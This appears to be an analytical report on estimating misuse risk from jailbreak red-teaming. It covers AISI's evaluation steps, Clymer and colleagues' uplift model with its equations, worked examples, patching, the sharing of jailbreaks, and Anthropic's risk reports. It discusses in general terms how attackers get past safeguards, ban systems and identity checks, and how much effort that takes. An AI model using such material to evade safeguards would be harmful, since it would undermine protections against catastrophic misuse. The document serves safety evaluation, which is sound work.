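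Payment-card fraudsters are an example of attackers who kept working. Allodi and colleagues note that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, which requires physical access, have a small set of exploits but update it rapidly. They contrast these criminals with web attackers, who leave most of the flaws available to them unused.

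## Turning effort measurements into risk estimates

Records of past attacks don't show how long people would have kept trying, so anyone turning a jailbreak time into a risk estimate needs another source for that figure. In May 2025 a group of researchers published a complete method for making these risk estimates. It combines the hours testers spent with experts' judgments of attackers' patience and chances of success, and the resulting risk estimate can depend far more on the experts' judgments than on the testers' hours.

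### AISI's five steps

The method builds on AISI's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, which divide the work into five steps.

1. The developer states what its safeguards have to prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, for example by having a red team attack the whole system or single parts of it. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess it.
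4. It plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were strong enough at release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its original claim, ideally after showing the reasoning to outside critics.

These steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. A developer could follow all five, find that an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak its model, and still not know whether seven hours is acceptable.

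### From testers' hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to answer that question. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In theirs, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than \$30,000, and a project counts as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

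Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Skilled red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and wording they like. The developer pays the red-teamers partly by results and makes sure they hold no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would be roughly one point on such a curve.

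Testers who keep losing their accounts get little testing done, so the developer switches bans off for this part. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. To set the added time, a second red team tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate how long those would take.

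This separate ban evaluation can matter more than the jailbreak test. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in seven hours but would have had five accounts banned in that time. If replacing each account takes two working days, the total is almost 11 working days, with more than nine tenths spent replacing accounts.

Treating a ban as a delay is a simplification, because some attackers could never get another account and the developer might report others to the police. Testing the parts separately can also miss failures between parts that work well alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that combined tests can expose these failures, although separate tests locate weaknesses more precisely.

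### The uplift model

The developer then puts the adjusted curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let $T$ be the time an attacker is willing to spend, with probability density $f_T(t)$. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ the expected damage from a successful attempt. Experts estimate all of these, along with an attacker's chance of success after time $t$, both without the model, $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, and with an unprotected version of it, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$.

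The expected annual harm without the model, and with the protected model, is

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

and the harm that the protected model adds is

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

The published formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$ instead of $p_{\text{none}}$, apparently by mistake. With $p_{\text{pre}}$, $U$ could never be above zero, so every protected model would seem to add no harm.

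The red team's results enter through $p_{\text{post}}$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day to an unprotected model, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress, but later. If 60 requests take 30 days without safeguards and evading the safeguards takes another 10, the attacker's chance of success on day 40 is what it would have been on day 30 without them. Safeguards reduce harm only because some attackers give up during the extra 10 days.

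The model rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model.
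6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers each day and gain nothing much from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious enough inputs. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. If a model makes a project look feasible to people who would never have considered it, the number of attempts will rise, and cautious estimates of jailbreak times will not correct for that. Sharing a jailbreak violates the third assumption, because one attacker's discovery helps all the others.

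### A worked example

Suppose a project needs 30 working days of help from a model, and anyone who gets all of that help succeeds. Attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 working days, which means that the same fraction of those remaining gives up each day. If the safeguards add $d$ days, the share who finish is

$$e^{-(30+d)/30},$$

so the safeguards reduce the number of successes by $1-e^{-d/30}$. The table applies this to AISI's seven-hour jailbreak, counting eight hours as a working day.

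| Situation | Days added | Successes per 100 attempts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 36.8 | – |
| Attackers find the jailbreak as fast as the expert | 0.875 | 35.7 | 3% |
| Novices take 100 times as long as the expert | 87.5 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Every request takes twice as long | 30 | 13.5 | 63% |
| Somebody publishes the jailbreak, and copying it takes 15 minutes | 0.03 | 36.7 | 0.1% |

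A measurement of seven hours could come from a safeguard that stops almost nobody or one that stops almost everybody. To tell which, a developer would first need to know how much longer a novice takes than an expert, and nobody has measured this ratio. Novices would succeed 25% less often if they took 10 times as long as experts, and half as often if they took 24 times as long.

Clymer and colleagues avoid guessing how much longer novices would take by using the experts' times directly. These experts are better at evading safeguards than the average novice, so this should overestimate the risk. In this example, the estimate would be 18 times as high as if novices took 100 times as long. They warn that very cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A company that wants a lower estimate has a strong incentive to argue for a large ratio of novice to expert time,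 and there is no data to contradict it.

Differences between novices also matter. Suppose 90% of them would take 700 hours to find a jailbreak and 10% would take seven, perhaps because they know somebody skilled. The average is about 631 hours, for which the formula gives a reduction of 93%. The correct figure is 85%, because the faster 10% account for two thirds of the remaining successes. A developer should therefore calculate the risk for each kind of attacker and then average the results, instead of averaging the times first.

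The exponential distribution is another guess. If everybody had exactly 50 days of patience, a seven-hour jailbreak would stop nobody, but doubling the time for each request would stop everybody. Another distribution has the same mean as the exponential but more very patient people, with a share $(1+t/30)^{-2}$ still working after $t$ days. Under it, the 700-hour jailbreak reduces successes by 83% instead of 95%. Three times as many of the original successes remain, and they come from the determined attackers a developer should worry about most.

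The formula can also overstate what a safeguard achieves. Suppose the project takes 90 days without AI. About five attempts in 100 would succeed without the model, compared with two in 100 for people who first spend 87.5 days on a jailbreak. Under the uplift equation, the protected model would reduce the harm in the world. In reality, a sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the number of successes would fall by only about 86%. The fifth assumption rules out both this choice and switching to a different AI model.

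### One-off and repeated effort

Safeguards that slow down every answer can prevent more successful attacks than safeguards that are hard to defeat once. In the example, adding one hour of delay to each hour of model help reduces successes by 63%, whereas an attacker who spends seven hours finding a way past the safeguards and then has unrestricted access is barely delayed.

Real jailbreaks seem to involve both kinds of effort. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives times for the four people or teams who passed all eight questions in the company's public challenge. They each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After they had answers to seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours of active work. The sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader.

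In the example, a one-off effort of 50 hours would by itself reduce successes by 19%. If the attacker also needed 36 more answers, at three hours each, the total added time would be almost 20 working days and the reduction would be 48%. Measuring only the time to a first universal jailbreak would leave out the repeated effort, which makes up more than two thirds of that total.

These figures are rough. Only one of the four winning entries was clearly a universal jailbreak, so the others may have needed more work per question than a better method would. The last question may have been the hardest, and attackers would probably get faster with practice. But a real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was good enough.

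A developer can also make attackers repeat their effort by patching jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the developer blocks it after one day, an attacker who needs help on 30 separate days has to find 30 jailbreaks. That adds 26 days and reduces successes by 58%. If each jailbreak works for 10 days, the attacker needs only three, and successes fall by only 8%.

A normal red-team test could miss this effect, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every request before the next patch. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled a set number of requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers to get more data on how well patches work.

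Anthropic's 2025 tests suggest that patching can be fast. Retraining a filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The company trained a filter on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise and tested it on attacks from the second half. The attack success rate dropped from 11% to 0.53%. The new filter also blocked more harmless material, and its false alarm rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

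But a developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. An attacker who works alone and avoids detection may keep using the same jailbreak for months.

### How sharing changes the estimate

Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the risk depends on how soon the developer notices and how much harm other people can do before the patch.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this situation with example inputs. After a universal jailbreak appeared, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still had weeks or months of other work to do. They conclude that a developer would act in time by fixing the problem or restricting access within one month.

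The three-month figure depends entirely on the inputs. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to make attempts, which seems optimistic if the news attracts attention. The published pseudo-code has an error that double-counts the progress of every attempt already under way when the jailbreak appears. If the simulation contains the same error, it overestimates how quickly the risk rises.

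The more serious problem is that attackers may not need access for weeks. In the example, attackers who start on the day of publication need at least 30 working days to finish, so a patch within six weeks would interrupt all of them. But if they could ask all their questions in an afternoon and save the answers, a patch the next morning would be too late.

Private sharing is harder to observe than publication. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) judges it unlikely that an attacker would buy a secret jailbreak on the black market. The company pays up to \$45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, so the seller would have to find buyers who won't report it for the reward. The buyer would also run an extra risk of detection. This reasoning applies to sales between strangers, but much less to a group like Boko Haram, whose fighters learned methods from people they already trusted.

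### Developers' risk arguments

As of early December 2026, no developer or evaluator appears to have published a risk estimate from the full uplift model. Anthropic declined to calculate one in 2025, saying that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm from this kind of misuse. Instead, it argued that it had put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks.

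The February report contains the most similar argument, in words instead of equations. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks that preserve most of the model's ability, and gives less weight to ones that work briefly or produce poor answers. The company admits that somebody might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and says it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case.

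A 2025 Anthropic forecast shows how much depends on this assumption. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. We can apply this to the worked example by giving each working day a one-in-five chance of being such a day. If attackers need help on 30 separate days, the long waits between those days reduce successes by 97.5%. If they can get everything they need on the first available day, the reduction is only 12%.

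In February 2026, Anthropic compared this forecast with what had happened. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreaks against its upgraded filters since May 2025, which was better than it had expected, but fixing the jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer than it had hoped.

The good result is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate filters, as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February it had given this less priority because the results weren't useful enough. It relied instead on rewards, outside testers and contractors who search criminal forums, and it acknowledged that the contractors might not have got into the right places.

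Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking filters for biology did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models, which affected about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

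Anthropic had said in 2025 that it would consider a period when its filters failed and the model answered harmful questions similar to, but worse than, a universal jailbreak being available. For these contractors, the filters were off for eleven months. The models were still trained to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic says that public jailbreaks defeat this training on most models. Getting a job at one of the vendors may therefore have been the easiest way to reach a model without filters, and no red-team test of the public product would have measured how hard that was.

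A later search of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, connects the point about length to the company's view that meaningful help takes weeks of repeated interaction. Anthropic nevertheless revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

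### Scales and minimum standards

Some evaluators avoid estimating harm. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which models should reliably resist known jailbreaks, and easily discovered combinations of them, in the five domains they tested. Failing the standard shows that the developer hasn't used defenses that other companies already use, though meeting it doesn't prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI doesn't need to convert its jailbreak prices into a chance of attack to apply this standard.

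In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of access, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The scale therefore accounts for whether a jailbreak has been shared, and it separates hacking skill from jailbreaking skill.

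The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Like the points in Common Criteria, this level can help people decide what to fix first, but it doesn't predict how many attacks will happen.

### Estimates that depend on expert judgment

Other researchers do estimate harm in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates of AI's effect depend on AI benchmark scores, so a developer would still have to work out how much the developer's own safeguards reduce that effect.

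*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the additional annual harm from releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. With safety filters, the estimate is \$7.9 billion if existing harm is \$100 billion a year, and \$78.7 billion if it is \$1 trillion. Both estimates are about 7.9% of the assumed baseline, so a tenfold uncertainty about existing harm becomes a tenfold uncertainty about the harm the model would add. Both also exceed the paper's \$1 billion benchmark. If the 7.9% is right, the added harm would exceed the benchmark unless existing harm were below about \$13 billion a year, so that conclusion is much firmer than the dollar figure.

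In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, too, doubling the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles the estimated harm, and a red team can't measure either one. They describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and recommend caution whenever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They also say the method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm or when there are many ways to cause it.

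Uplift trials could replace some of the guesses about how likely an attacker is to succeed with and without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on this comparison, because current evaluations rely heavily on benchmarks and red-teaming. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that people often base decisions on these trials without understanding where the trials' assumptions stop applying. Anthropic also says it can't easily tell from good test results how much a model would help an attacker over a project lasting months.

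### Checking a forecast against later misuse

There also appears to be no published comparison of this kind of model's harm forecasts with the misuse that followed. Anthropic's review of its jailbreak forecast comes closest, but that forecast was about how often jailbreaks would be available, not how much harm they would cause.

Counting attacks would be a slow way to test forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer predicts one successful attack per century. If that is right, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 90%. If the true rate is ten times as high, the chance is still 37%, so ten years without a successful attack would do little to distinguish the two rates.

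Developers' records of misuse can't answer the question either. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. These cases show that some people try, but they don't include anyone the company failed to detect.

The individual inputs are easier to check. A developer could predict how many days people will keep trying after their first refusal, how many will return after a ban, and how long jailbreaks will survive before a patch, then compare each prediction with its logs six months later. The logs would undercount people who open new accounts or move to another model. Even so, the developer could find out, without waiting for an attack, if attackers had persisted for 60 days on average instead of 30. In that case, the 700-hour jailbreak in the worked example would reduce successes by 77%, not 95%.
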